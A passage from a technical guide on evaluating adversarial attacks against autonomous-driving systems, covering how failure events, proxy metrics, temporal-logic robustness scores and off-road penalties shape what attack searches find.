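showing a fake sign works with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 0.5 and five chances, hiding a sign works 3.1% of the time and planting a fake one works 96.9% of the time. The full formula lets f vary with distance. An attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half averages 50%, but it can never hide a sign and can always plant one. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formula to RP₂ over the last 30 m, the attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

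Memory doesn't fully explain the results, though. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and both successful combinations were against a car with memory.

Fake signs have since worked on commercial cars, as the formula would suggest. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), false speed-limit and children-crossing signs appeared on the displays of two commercial cars in 97% of runs. The testers cleared each car's memory between runs so that one success could not carry over into the next. But both studies measured success by the display, which shows the output of the sign-recognition system, and neither shows a car braking or speeding up because of an attack.

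An attack that fools the detector may not change how the vehicle drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore printed patches that a detector misclassified as stop signs. In several cases, the detector reported stop signs at a high rate but the vehicle didn't stop. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found a similar mismatch for general disturbances not optimised as attacks. None of the five disturbances that caused the largest errors in the camera model offline were among the five that caused the most failures in vehicle-in-the-loop tests.

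### Steering errors that cancel out

A tester who judges the whole vehicle can still measure the wrong thing. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on simulated roads to make a driving model crash or leave its lane. The model was end-to-end, so a single network turned camera images into steering, throttle and braking. They compared three search objectives: the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view, the sum of the absolute differences from the steering in the baseline run, and the distance between the attacked path and the baseline path.

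In two of the three driving tasks, going straight and turning left, summed steering was almost the same for a successful attack, an unsuccessful one and no attack. That makes it a poor criterion for success in those tasks, even though looking for the lines that produce the most steering to the left seems the natural way to push a car off the road to the left.

On the straight road, the car swerved and then steered back, which the model had learned to do because its training included starts from displaced positions. Steering to the right counts as positive and steering to the left as negative, so the two movements cancelled out in the steering total. For instance, a car that steers −0.3 for ten frames and +0.3 for the next ten has a total of zero, the same as a car that never left its lane, although its absolute differences from a straight baseline add up to 6. In the left turn, the successful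 attack also changed the throttle, so the car sped up and got further along its path, which a steering total doesn't capture.

The choice between summed steering and absolute differences had a large effect on what the search found. On the straight road, 99% of the 600 runs guided by summed steering were safe, compared with 22.7% of those guided by absolute differences. In the right turn, where the sum did distinguish the cases, it led to collisions in 9.5% of runs, compared with 95.2% for absolute differences. The left turn was less clear-cut, because summed steering never caused a collision but still put the car in the opposite lane in 81.8% of runs.

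Absolute differences have drawbacks too, since they don't distinguish left from right and a car that steers jerkily within its lane can score highly. Boloor and colleagues therefore recorded collisions, time off the road and time in the opposite lane separately from the number that guided the search.

### Frozen cars and hijacked cars

End-to-end systems often have no separate list of detected objects for a tester to check, so researchers tend to evaluate the driving as a whole. A popular measure is route completion, the share of the planned route that the car covers. It falls whenever the car stops, whatever the reason, but security researchers have long distinguished between kinds of failure. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses "integrity violation" for an attack that makes the system do something unintended, such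 as steer the wrong way, and "availability violation" for one that leaves the system unable to do its job.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of failure event matters. The researchers attacked the camera images of SimLingo, a driving system, on ten simulated routes, altering one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route with no failures. The table gives the results for their own method, AFM, and three others.

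| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes with a severe route deviation | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (colour changes) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 0% | 70% |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 20% | 60% |
| FGSM (simple pixel noise) | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 10% | 70% |

The strongest attack depends on the metric. NCF is strongest by route completion, AFM by off-road rate and FGSM by collisions. FGSM's result may be partly because the cars it attacked drove further and had more chances to hit something. NCF had been the weakest of the six methods in open-loop tests on the same system, which counted a collision, a road departure or a large lane deviation as a success. In daytime scenes, it succeeded in 32% of attempts, compared with 87% for AFM.

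Zeng, He and colleagues describe the effect of NCF as "static freezing" and that of AFM as "active hijacking". The distinction is useful, but these columns only partly support it. The car also got stuck on six of the ten routes under AFM, and the totals don't show whether it stalled at the start or came to rest after leaving the road. How dangerous freezing is also depends on where it happens. The researchers consider it a minor threat, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane endangers everyone behind it.

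Boloor and colleagues define "hijacking" more strictly, requiring the car to take the turn the attacker wants at a junction without committing any infraction. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 25.9%, depending on the intended and forced directions. Under this definition, a car that left the road would be a failed hijack, and a criterion based on collisions would miss every successful hijack.

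A combined score like SafeBench's can hide the difference completely. The leaderboard score that Sahu and colleagues used is

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty.

The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. Three Transfuser runs on the same 1,130 m route show the effect.

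| Attack on the camera | Route completed | Infractions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur in every frame | 64.8% | 11 collisions, 3 red lights | 0.13 |
| Strong electromagnetic interference in every frame | 0.26% | None | 0.26 |
| Blur in every fourth frame | 100% | 3 collisions | 18 |

The first two scores are almost equal, but one car crashed repeatedly while covering most of the route and the other moved about 3 m and stopped. The third run is more troubling because its car scored about 70 times as high as the one that stopped and hurt nobody, even though its penalty of 0.18 (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) corresponds to hitting one pedestrian and two vehicles.

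The other system tested, Interfuser, shows why the baseline run matters for these events too. Without any attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. Under several attacks, it finished the route. A tester who counted timeouts as failures would have blamed the attack for the system's usual slow driving, or found that some attacks improved its performance. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since the test used only one route.

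### A procedure for choosing the events

Testers must choose one event that determines whether the attack succeeded, and they should also record the other events. The steps below use the example of an attack that hides a stop sign.

1. Take the harm from the written test objective and express it as something the vehicle does. "The car runs the stop sign" becomes "the front bumper crosses the stop line before the car has stopped". This is the primary event. If the claim concerns only the detector, the primary event is a missed sign, and the results shouldn't mention traffic violations.
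2. Set the threshold and the time window before the search starts. For a driver-assistance system, the window should reflect how quickly a human could take over.
3. Run the scenario several times without the attack. If the car crosses the line anyway, discard the scenario. For a deviation, subtract what the baseline run already shows.
4. List the other ways in which the run could go wrong and make each a secondary event. Here these are a collision, a departure from the drivable area (whose geometry needs rules of its own), a route deviation, a standstill and a timeout. If the attack paralyses the car 50 m before the line, it has failed at its stated aim, but the standstill will be on record.
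5. Log the component's output by distance or time. If the car stops correctly, the log shows whether the detector saw the sign, the tracker remembered it, or the attack worked only after braking had begun.
6. Record when each event happened. A car that gets stuck after leaving the road then looks different from one that never moved.
7. Report every event separately for the same set of eligible runs. If the primary event turns out to be rare and a secondary one common, run a new test with the secondary event as its stated target.

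For the cut-in, contact with the adversary remains the primary event, and the road departure in run C is recorded as a secondary event.

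## Turning the failure event into a number the search can follow

In the cut-in test, the failure event is contact between the tested vehicle and the adversary. If the search is scored only on whether the cars touched, a near miss of 20 cm scores the same as a gap of 40 m, and the search is reduced to random guessing. If one setting in 10,000 leads to a crash, finding one takes about 10,000 runs. At 28 seconds a run, the average in the detailed simulator of Sorokin and colleagues, that takes more than three days.

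*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) notes that true-or-false verdicts don't suit this kind of search and that graded verdicts made it practical. Testers therefore guide the search with a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they care about.

### Distance, time and speed

The simplest proxies are physical measurements, such as minimum distance, time to collision and impact speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and the search normally uses its smallest value in the run. Impact speed is the relative speed of the cars when they touch. The table applies all three to some invented runs.

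| What the tested vehicle does | Minimum distance | Smallest time to collision | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes gently (1.5 m/s²) and stops 1 m behind a car at a red light | 1 m | 1.2 s | none |
| Brakes hard (7 m/s²) behind a slower car on a motorway, with 3 m to spare | 3 m | 0.9 s | none |
| Follows 2 m behind another car, both at a steady 30 m/s | 2 m | infinite | none |
| Bumps a parked car while parking | 0 m | 0 s | 0.5 m/s |
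| Meets an oncoming car that swerves into its lane | 0 m | 0 s | 40 m/s |

Minimum distance misleadingly ranks the ordinary stop at the red light as the closest call of the three runs without contact, ahead of an emergency stop on a motorway. A search that uses it may return mostly queues and parking manoeuvres.

Time to collision ranks those two runs correctly but fails on the tailgating car. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the run looks perfectly safe. But if the car in front braked at 6 m/s², the two cars would collide after 0.8 seconds, before most drivers could react. The safe-distance formula from Dynasto works better here because, with its settings, it requires a gap of 11 m at this speed, which puts the tested vehicle 9 m too close.

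Impact speed is zero in every run without a crash, so until the search finds its first collision, it is no better a guide than a yes-or-no verdict. After that, it favours head-on crashes, which the tested vehicle may have had no way to avoid. Impact speed is still worth recording because distance does not measure severity. In D4+, the average speed difference in successful attacks with fixed patterns was between 5.9 and 8.9 km/h, but the worst crash reached 25 km/h, and all of them were the same kind of success under the formula.

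Averaging a measurement over the run can also hide a brief near-collision. The search in *SafePlanner* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the average distance to the other vehicle, the average offset from the lane centre and the difference in heading from the lane. The paper acknowledges that distance and hazard may not be linearly related. Suppose one car stays 40 m from the tested vehicle for 19 seconds, then almost touches it for one second. Its average distance is about 38 m, so a car that follows at a steady 20 m looks more dangerous.

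### What a distance-only search misses

Even when a small gap indicates danger, a search for the smallest gap tends to find the same crash repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* shows this with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier genetic search guided by distance. In 1,600 search steps on a straight road, AV-Fuzzer made Apollo crash 302 times on average, but the crashes fell into only five types. The search kept selecting the scenarios with the smallest gaps as parents for the next batch, and their offspring repeated the same near miss.

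The paper's own method found 310 collisions of 11 types in the same number of steps. Its first stage searches for conflicts, defined as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other, and scores each run by the number of conflicts in it. The time between the two arrivals is the conflict time. A car that crosses the tested vehicle's path two seconds ahead of it may be 30 m away when the tested vehicle gets there, so a search scored by distance would probably discard the scenario.

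The next stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into crashes. Its score is

average of (3 − conflict time) + (3 − shortest conflict time).

A run with conflict times of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.4 seconds scores 1.7 + 2.6 = 4.3. The score rises as the vehicles' arrival times get closer together.

The change of objective explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the conflict stage and kept everything else, the method still found seven types of collision. MOSAT, another earlier method guided by proximity, found nine, apparently because it makes larger changes to each scenario. The collision types describe how the vehicles moved, so 11 types don't necessarily come from 11 different software faults.

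Minimum distance also gives every crash the same value, zero, so a search that has found one collision has no reason to look for a worse one. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, extend the scale beyond contact:

score = −(minimum distance) if the cars never touch
score = ½ × (impact speed) if they do

In the cut-in, run A ends with a gap of 1.4 m and scores −1.4, while run B ends in a crash at 2.7 m/s and scores +1.35. The search can now improve from a distant miss to a near miss, then to a light crash and a severe one.

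This score has its own weaknesses. It treats each car as a point, as Javanmardi and colleagues acknowledge. If the points are the cars' centres, two cars 4.5 m long that touch bumper to bumper would still score −4.5. A fast adversary can also raise the score without any mistake by the tested vehicle. In their trials, the tested vehicle drove a fixed path at 5 m/s and could not react, while the adversary could go as fast as 30 m/s. A right-angle collision at those speeds scores 15.2, nearly all of it due to the adversary.

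They dealt with repetition by grouping scenarios according to the angle between the cars and the side on which they met. In one intersection run, a search that kept its settings varied returned six scenarios but only two kinds of encounter, so varied inputs don't guarantee varied crashes. The search that kept the angles varied returned four scenarios, all different.

### Robustness, a score for a whole rule

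Most success criteria have more than one part. In the cut-in, the tested vehicle must touch the adversary and the adversary must stay on the drivable area. Signal temporal logic, a close relative of the metric temporal logic used in D4+, expresses such rules by combining measurements such as gaps and speeds with "always" and "eventually". In both notations, the robustness value is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. It follows from a few operations:

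| Part of the rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A measurement is above a limit | measurement − limit |
| A measurement is below a limit | limit − measurement |
| not A | the value for A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over time |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over time |

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it.

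Suppose a simulator records a cut-in at five moments. A collision means the gap is below zero, so the robustness of the collision condition at each moment is the gap with its sign reversed. The road margin is the adversary's distance from the edge of the road, and is negative when the adversary is over the edge.

| Moment | Gap | Robustness of "collision" | Road margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | −10 | 1.2 m |
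| 2 | 6 m | −6 | 0.8 m |
| 3 | 2 m | −2 | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 0.5 m | −0.5 | −0.4 m |
| 5 | 3 m | −3 | 0.2 m |

The value of "eventually a collision" is the largest number in its column, −0.5, and the value of "always on the road" is the smallest road margin, −0.4. The whole rule, "eventually a collision and always on the road", takes the smaller of the two, −0.5. The attack failed because this value is negative, and the collision part was further from success than the road part.

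If the gap at moment 4 is instead −0.2 m, the cars overlap slightly, and the collision part rises to +0.2 and is satisfied. The road part is still −0.4, so the whole rule, which takes the minimum of the two, is also −0.4. The crash doesn't count because the adversary left the road to hit the tested vehicle. Taking the minimum avoids the weakness that a plain sum of the two parts would share with a penalty.

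A tester who uses this formula needs a distance measure that can become negative. Zeng and colleagues use a signed distance between the vehicles' outlines. In a simulator where car bodies barely overlap, counting a gap below a few centimetres as contact may be simpler.

D4+ shows how testers can apply such a rule with existing tools. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues described the scene in Scenic, a programming language that lets testers give each setting a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. They searched for attacks with VerifAI, a testing tool that works with the CARLA simulator and includes several optimisation methods. In such a set-up, Scenic defines what can vary and VerifAI uses the robustness value to choose what to try next. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with several objectives per specification, uses the same minimum and maximum operations. None of these tools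 can check whether a formula describes the harm the tester has in mind.

### Terms in different units

The minimum and maximum compare numbers without regard to units, even when one is in metres and the other in kilometres per hour. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must always stay below 100 km/h and reaches 90, which gives a robustness of 10. Suppose the same safety rule also requires a minimum gap, and the car keeps 5 m more than it needs. The robustness of the whole rule is 5, the smaller of the two margins, so a search that tries to break the rule will work on the gap. If the tester records the same drive in metres per second, the speed margin becomes 2.8 and the search will work on speed instead.

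Changing a unit can't turn a positive robustness value negative, so it affects only the guidance the search receives, not the verdict. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that a robustness value that mixes units has no direct physical meaning.

An example in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows how badly robustness can mislead when the parts of a rule are measured on different scales. The rule is that a vehicle's speed stays below 50 for ten seconds or its engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute within thirty. In the example run, the speed never exceeds 5 and the engine never exceeds 1,000. The speed part has a robustness of 45 and the engine part −1,700, so the whole rule has the larger value, 45. The run is about as far from breaking the rule as it could be,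 because the speed part's robustness can never exceed 50. But on a scale that runs into the thousands, 45 looks close to zero, as if the run had almost broken the rule.

The usual remedy is to divide each term by a typical or maximum value before comparing them. In this example, dividing the speed term by its maximum of 50 gives 0.9, which correctly shows that the run is far from a violation. Chalupa and colleagues suggest using the system's known operating limits. Zeng and colleagues give each type of measurement a fixed nominal scale across all scenarios.

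Choosing the scales still takes judgement, because they determine which part the search works on. In the five-moment example, the collision part was −0.5 and the road part −0.4. If the tester divides gaps by 10 m and road margins by 1 m, these become −0.05 and −0.4, and the search works mainly on the road part. The test report should therefore list the scales, like any other setting.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the "scale problem" and approaches it differently, using a bandit algorithm, which divides its attempts among several options according to how well each has worked so far.

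### One term hiding progress on another

A minimum reflects only its smallest term, even when all the terms use the same unit. In the original five-moment run, the collision part was −0.5 and the road part was −0.4. If the search finds a setting that keeps the adversary 0.1 m inside the road throughout, the road part rises to +0.1. The value of the whole rule stays at −0.5, so the search may discard that setting even though it satisfies the road part.

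"Eventually" and "always" hide progress over time in the same way. An adversary that stays close to the tested vehicle for ten seconds scores no better than one that comes equally close for a moment.

The switching between terms also makes the score awkward to optimise. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that nested minimums and maximums, together with a complex simulator, generally produce a function with kinks and many separate low points. Many testers therefore use search methods that need no gradient, such as the genetic and Bayesian searches described earlier.

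Some researchers have changed the operations instead. The 2015 paper on time robustness adds versions of "eventually" and "until" that average over time. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) tried an additive form of robustness, in which progress on any part can count. Whether it worked better than the standard form depended on both the system and the rule.

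Zeng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the minimum. For values v₁, v₂ and so on, it is

−0.1 × ln(e^(−v₁/0.1) + e^(−v₂/0.1) + …)

For −0.5 and −0.4, this gives −0.531. When the road part improves from −0.4 to +0.1, the result rises to −0.500. The improvement is small, but a gradient-based search can use it.

The approximation must not overestimate the true value. Suppose the rule is "eventually a collision" and the two best moments both have a value of −0.05, so the attack has narrowly failed. The usual smooth maximum gives +0.02, and the search would stop at a run that the final check rejects. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a weighted average, which gives −0.05 here and never exceeds the true maximum, so the exact rule holds whenever their smooth score is zero or more.

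They also score each clause separately and add up the squared shortfalls. A clause with value v contributes (0.1 − v)² while v is below 0.1, and nothing once it reaches 0.1. For −0.5 and −0.4 the total is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and solving the road problem reduces it to 0.36. Progress on either clause now lowers the total, but a clause that holds by a wide margin can't compensate for one that fails. The exact check still requires every clause to hold.

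On 400 cut-in and braking cases, the proposed method produced valid scenarios 71% of the time, as judged by separate software. The rate was 57% for a hand-written weighted sum, after 480 runs to tune its weights for each scenario type, and 18% for a single smooth minimum over all clauses and vehicles.

These figures don't show that their way of combining the terms is better, because the methods also differed in other ways. The most important difference was probably the rule that each clause may move only one vehicle. Without that rule, their method fell to 1%, because the clauses that protect the tested vehicle also pushed the attacker away. An ordinary weighted sum of the same clauses, also without the rule, reached at most 8%.

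The wording of a clause can also cause masking. Suppose a clause for the tested vehicle reads "it stays behind the attacker or the attacker is in another lane". If the part about the attacker's lane has the larger value, changes in the tested vehicle's driving have almost no effect on the score. Zeng and colleagues therefore write the tested vehicle's clauses in terms of things that vehicle controls.

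### Sign errors

The search should lower the robustness if the formula describes safe driving and raise it if the formula describes a successful attack. Papers use both conventions, and it is easy to mix them up.

In D4+, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write that the attacker "wants to minimize the robustness", but the equation directly below maximises it. The equation is right because their formula describes the attacker's goal. Minimising would be right in the more common set-up, where the formula is a safety rule. The mistake seems to be only in the text, since their searches found many successful attacks.

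Programming the sentence instead of the equation would produce a very different search. Suppose that in one run two followers come 0.5 m closer than the safety distance, while the attacker keeps 2 m more distance than it needs. The robustness is the smaller of +0.5 and +2, which is +0.5. In another run, every car stays 12 m beyond the safety distance. The followers' part is −12 and the attacker's part is +12, so the robustness is −12. A search for the lowest value would select the second run, which contains no failure, and the tester might conclude that the cars are safe.

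*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese, 2021) uses a formula that describes correct behaviour by the tested vehicle. The learned adversary receives a reward of e^(−robustness), so lower robustness gives a higher reward. The reward is 0.37 for a run that satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1, and 2.72 for one that violates it by 1. The exponential makes the choice of scale even more important, because a violation of 10 gives a reward of about 22,000.

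Researchers also disagree about whether a robustness of zero satisfies the rule. Zeng and colleagues count it as satisfying the rule, Sun and colleagues count it as a violation, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues leave it undecided. This rarely matters for a distance, which is almost never exactly zero, but it matters for an equality such as "the signal is on". Sun and colleagues define the robustness of an equality as minus the size of the difference, so it can't be higher than zero. Read literally, a rule that requires an equality would count as broken even when the vehicle meets it exactly.

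### TrashFuzz and the many ways to break a law

Traffic laws are especially prone to masking because there are often several ways to break them. For example, a rule might require speed to stay above 10 and below 100. At a speed of 30, the margins are 20 and 70, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 20. A search that lowers the robustness will slow the car down and may never try to make it exceed 100.

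Sun and colleagues avoid this in TrashFuzz, a tool that tries to make a vehicle break traffic laws by rearranging ordinary roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees. Using a method from an earlier tool, LawBreaker, it splits the speed rule into "always above 10" and "always below 100" and tries to violate each separately. Breaking any of the smaller rules also breaks the original law, so the split doesn't loosen the criterion. Splitting turned 24 Chinese traffic laws, with some sub-clauses counted as separate laws, into 82 goals.

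The search starts with a random layout that follows official and commercial guidelines for placing such objects. It changes each object in turn, simulates the results and crosses off every goal that the vehicle has violated. For the remaining goals, it calculates

(old robustness − new robustness) / (old setting − new setting)

and continues from the change with the largest value, ignoring the sign. Since this compares slopes across different goals, the problem of units can return. A goal in kilometres per hour has a slope 3.6 times as steep as the same goal in metres per second.

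Sun and colleagues also say that a positive slope means the change increased the robustness, which is another small sign error. If a bin moves from 10 m to 8 m and the robustness falls from 5 to 3, the slope is still +1. The error doesn't affect which change the search selects, because that choice doesn't depend on the sign.

TrashFuzz induced violations of 15 of the 24 laws when run on Apollo 7.0. LawBreaker, which changes the behaviour of other road users instead, had induced violations of 14. In most of the TrashFuzz cases, Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed, often because it mistook a bin for a pedestrian or a cyclist. In one case, an arrangement of bins overloaded the perception software and Apollo took a red light for green. The count of 15 gives the same weight to waiting too long and running a red light.

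To compare the search methods, Sun and colleagues gave LawBreaker's genetic search the same roadside objects and the same limit of 620 simulations. The table shows the average number of goals violated over four rounds.

| Objects on the roadside | TrashFuzz | LawBreaker's search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.75 | 18.25 |
| 5 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 15.75 | 12 |
| 1 | 13.25 | 11.25 |

TrashFuzz violated more goals than the genetic search at every number of objects, but results varied widely between rounds. With seven objects, TrashFuzz violated between 17 and 22 goals per round, and the genetic search between 15 and 23.

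Apollo violated seven goals on average even with no objects. More than a third of the 19.75 violations with seven objects may therefore be unrelated to the attack. Sun and colleagues don't report subtracting the violations that occurred without objects, so Apollo may also break some of the 15 laws when the roadside is empty.

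## When leaving the drivable area is rewarded

In the five-moment cut-in, the adversary was 0.4 m over the edge of the road when it hit the tested vehicle, so the crash didn't count. If the criterion had required only contact, the crash would have counted, and the search would have gone on to find more like it.

Such a shortcut across the verge is one of three ways that leaving the road can spoil a test. The tested vehicle may also leave the road in a run that counts as safe under the criterion, or leave it to avoid a crash and fail the test for doing so. A stricter rule for the adversary stops only the shortcuts.

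*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of departures that a collision count would miss. It trained driving policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that ends a simulation when the tested vehicle reaches its destination, crashes, or crosses a road edge or a yellow median line. The table shows how three of these policies performed in scenarios from CAT, an earlier scenario generator. Each figure is the median of four training runs.

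| Scenarios used in training | Arrived | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| CAT | 32% | 32% | 40% |
| SEAL | 42% | 32% | 24% |

If only collisions count as failures, training on CAT's scenarios cut failures by nearly a third. But the policy reached its destination no more often than before, because it left the road almost twice as often. The simulator ends each run when the car leaves the road, so nobody knows how many of those cars would have hit something soon after.

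Departures to avoid a crash are harder to judge, because the judgment depends on what else the vehicle could have done. In run C of the cut-in, the tested vehicle swerved 1.9 m to the right and ended up 0.4 m outside the drivable area. A driver who reacts after one second has one more second before contact. Braking at 2.5 m/s² in that second is enough to avoid the crash, while moving 1.9 m sideways requires a lateral acceleration of 2 × 1.9 / 1² = 3.8 m/s². Braking was gentler and would have kept the vehicle on the road, so it is reasonable to count the departure as a fault.

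Suppose the obstacle is a stationary car, and the tested vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and starts to respond 20 m away. Stopping requires a deceleration of 20² / (2 × 20) = 10 m/s², which is about the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt. The sideways move still requires only 3.8 m/s². Putting two wheels on the verge may be the best response, and a criterion that counts every departure from the drivable area as a failure would penalise it.

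### Deciding when a vehicle is off the road

A test for departures has to specify which part of the vehicle counts, how far over the edge it must be, and for how long. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades departures by which part of the vehicle is outside. The system alters the path of one background car in a recorded scene so that it harasses the tested vehicle, then renders the result as video. At every timestep, it checks the centre and four corners of the background car's outline. It counts a centre outside the drivable area as a severe violation and a corner outside as a mild one, because human drivers also occasionally put a wheel over the kerb.

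The centre test is lenient, especially for large vehicles. If a car 1.8 m wide drives parallel to the edge, its centre crosses only when its side is 0.9 m over. For a lorry 2.5 m wide, the figure is 1.25 m. A car 4.5 m long that leaves the road nose first can have 2.25 m of its body over the edge before its centre crosses.

Checking only the vehicle's corners can detect a very small overlap with the non-drivable area, but it can miss a narrow traffic island that passes between them. Checking whether the vehicle's entire footprint stays inside the drivable area avoids this. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes such a check in the driving benchmark NAVSIM.

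The next table applies four possible tests to run C and three other invented departures. In each, the car is 1.8 m wide and stays parallel to the edge. *Beyond Policy Support* uses the 0.5 m limit.

| Departure | Overlap and time | Centre outside | Corner outside | Over 0.5 m | Over 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run C, swerving round the adversary | 0.4 m for 1 s | no | yes | no | no |
| Clipping the inside of a bend | 0.1 m for 0.3 s | no | yes | no | no |
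| Sliding off in a skid | 1.5 m for 0.5 s | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Driving with two wheels on the verge | 0.4 m for 8 s | no | yes | no | yes |

The corner test gives the same result for all four cases. The centre test and the depth limit both pick out the skid, but only the time limit catches the car that drives along the verge for eight seconds. A tester who cares about both the skid and the verge driving needs two limits joined by "or".

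The time between checks also matters. At 20 m/s, a car checked twice a second travels 10 m between checks, so the whole skid could just about fit between two of them. Checking ten times a second reduces the distance to 2 m.

A search also needs a measure of how far a vehicle is outside the drivable area. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded penalty of 1 − d/p, where d is the distance from the vehicle's centre to the nearest non-drivable point and p is the distance at which the penalty begins. If p is 2 m, a car whose centre is 1.5 m from the edge gets a penalty of 0.25, and one at 0.5 m gets 0.75. This pushes the adversary away from the edge before it crosses. Taken literally, though, d is zero everywhere off the road, so a car 5 m into a field gets the same penalty as one whose centre has just crossed, and the penalty doesn't guide the search back towards the road. A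 signed distance that keeps growing outside the road would solve this.

None of these measurements can be more accurate than the map. One way to check the map is to replay human drives and see how often the simulator records a departure. When Stoler, Navarro and colleagues did this on 100 difficult real scenes, the simulator recorded the human driver as off the road in 2% of them. They attribute such failures to the limitations of re-simulation. Whatever the cause, if a driving system had an off-road rate of 2% in the same scenes, that would not be evidence of bad driving.

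Map and position errors also set a minimum depth for counting a departure. If the mapped edge may be off by 0.2 m and the vehicle's position by 0.1 m, an overlap of less than 0.3 m may not have happened. Run C still counts as a departure because it exceeds this minimum, though only by 10 cm, but clipping the bend doesn't count.

When a detailed map isn't available, the drivable area can be estimated from camera images. *RiskStage* compared such estimates with drivable areas taken from high-definition maps, using 150 scenes. The generator found valid scenarios in 80.0% of scenes with the maps and 79.3% with the estimates, a difference of one scene. This shows that estimated edges are good enough for generating scenarios, but not that the two sources agree on whether a particular wheel was over the edge, which a verdict depends on.

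### What a shortcut is worth to the adversary

Testers often try to keep the adversary on the road by deducting points when it leaves. Suppose a collision earns 10 points and leaving the road costs 2. The adversary can stay on the road and hit the tested vehicle with probability 0.3, or cut across the verge and hit it with probability 0.9. The expected scores are

on the road: 0.3 × 10 = 3
across the verge: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

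An adversary trained to maximise its score will therefore learn to use the verge, even though the tester has penalised it. To reverse the choice, the penalty must exceed 6. In general, the requirement is

penalty > collision reward × (hit probability across the verge − hit probability on the road).

The required penalty changes as the tested vehicle improves. If the vehicle learns to avoid most on-road attacks and their probability of success falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 6 to 8. A penalty of 7, which was enough at first, now gives the verge plan an expected score of 2 points, compared with 1 for the on-road plan. Since the two plans' probabilities of success can't differ by more than 1, any penalty above 10 is enough in this example, provided that the verge plan always leaves the road.

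A penalty applied at every timestep off the road favours adversaries that cross the verge quickly. If the adversary loses 2 points per step, a two-step crossing loses 4 points and is still worthwhile, while a three-step crossing loses 6 and makes the plans equal. Points for closeness, like the one point per step available in Dynasto, can also make crossing the verge the better plan if it lets the adversary stay near the tested vehicle for longer.

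Keeping the adversary on the road doesn't remove every loophole. Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, trained an adversary to ram another car. They penalised it for straying more than a set distance from its planned route, which left it room to manoeuvre. Without this penalty and the reward terms for reaching a goal and steering smoothly, the adversary learned to circle in the roadway at top speed and block the other car's route. It would have hit the car often without leaving the road, but the crashes would have varied little.

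### Larger penalties, hard constraints and strict rankings

A tester who finds that the adversary has driven onto the roadside verge can increase the penalty for leaving the road, reject those runs, or rank staying on the road above everything else. The table applies each method to the two plans above.

| Method | Result for the two plans | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty raised to 7 | The road wins by 3 points to 2. | It stops working when the hit probabilities change. |
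| Hard constraint | Hits across the verge don't count, so the road wins by 0.3 to 0. | The search learns nothing from a rejected run. |
| Strict ranking | The road wins before anyone compares the hits. | The smallest departure outweighs any collision. |

Increasing the penalty is the easiest change to make, and it works with any search or learning method that uses a numerical score. A very high penalty is the obvious response to the moving threshold, but it can keep the adversary from finding valid attacks. An adversary that is still learning leaves the road often, and if it loses 1,000 points each time, its safest policy is to stay away from the edge. It may then never try a valid attack such as a cut-in from the outer lane.

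A hard constraint rejects every run in which the adversary leaves the drivable area, no matter how well the run scores otherwise. But like any pass-or-fail test, it gives the search little guidance, because it treats an adversary that was 5 cm over the edge the same as one that drove through a field.

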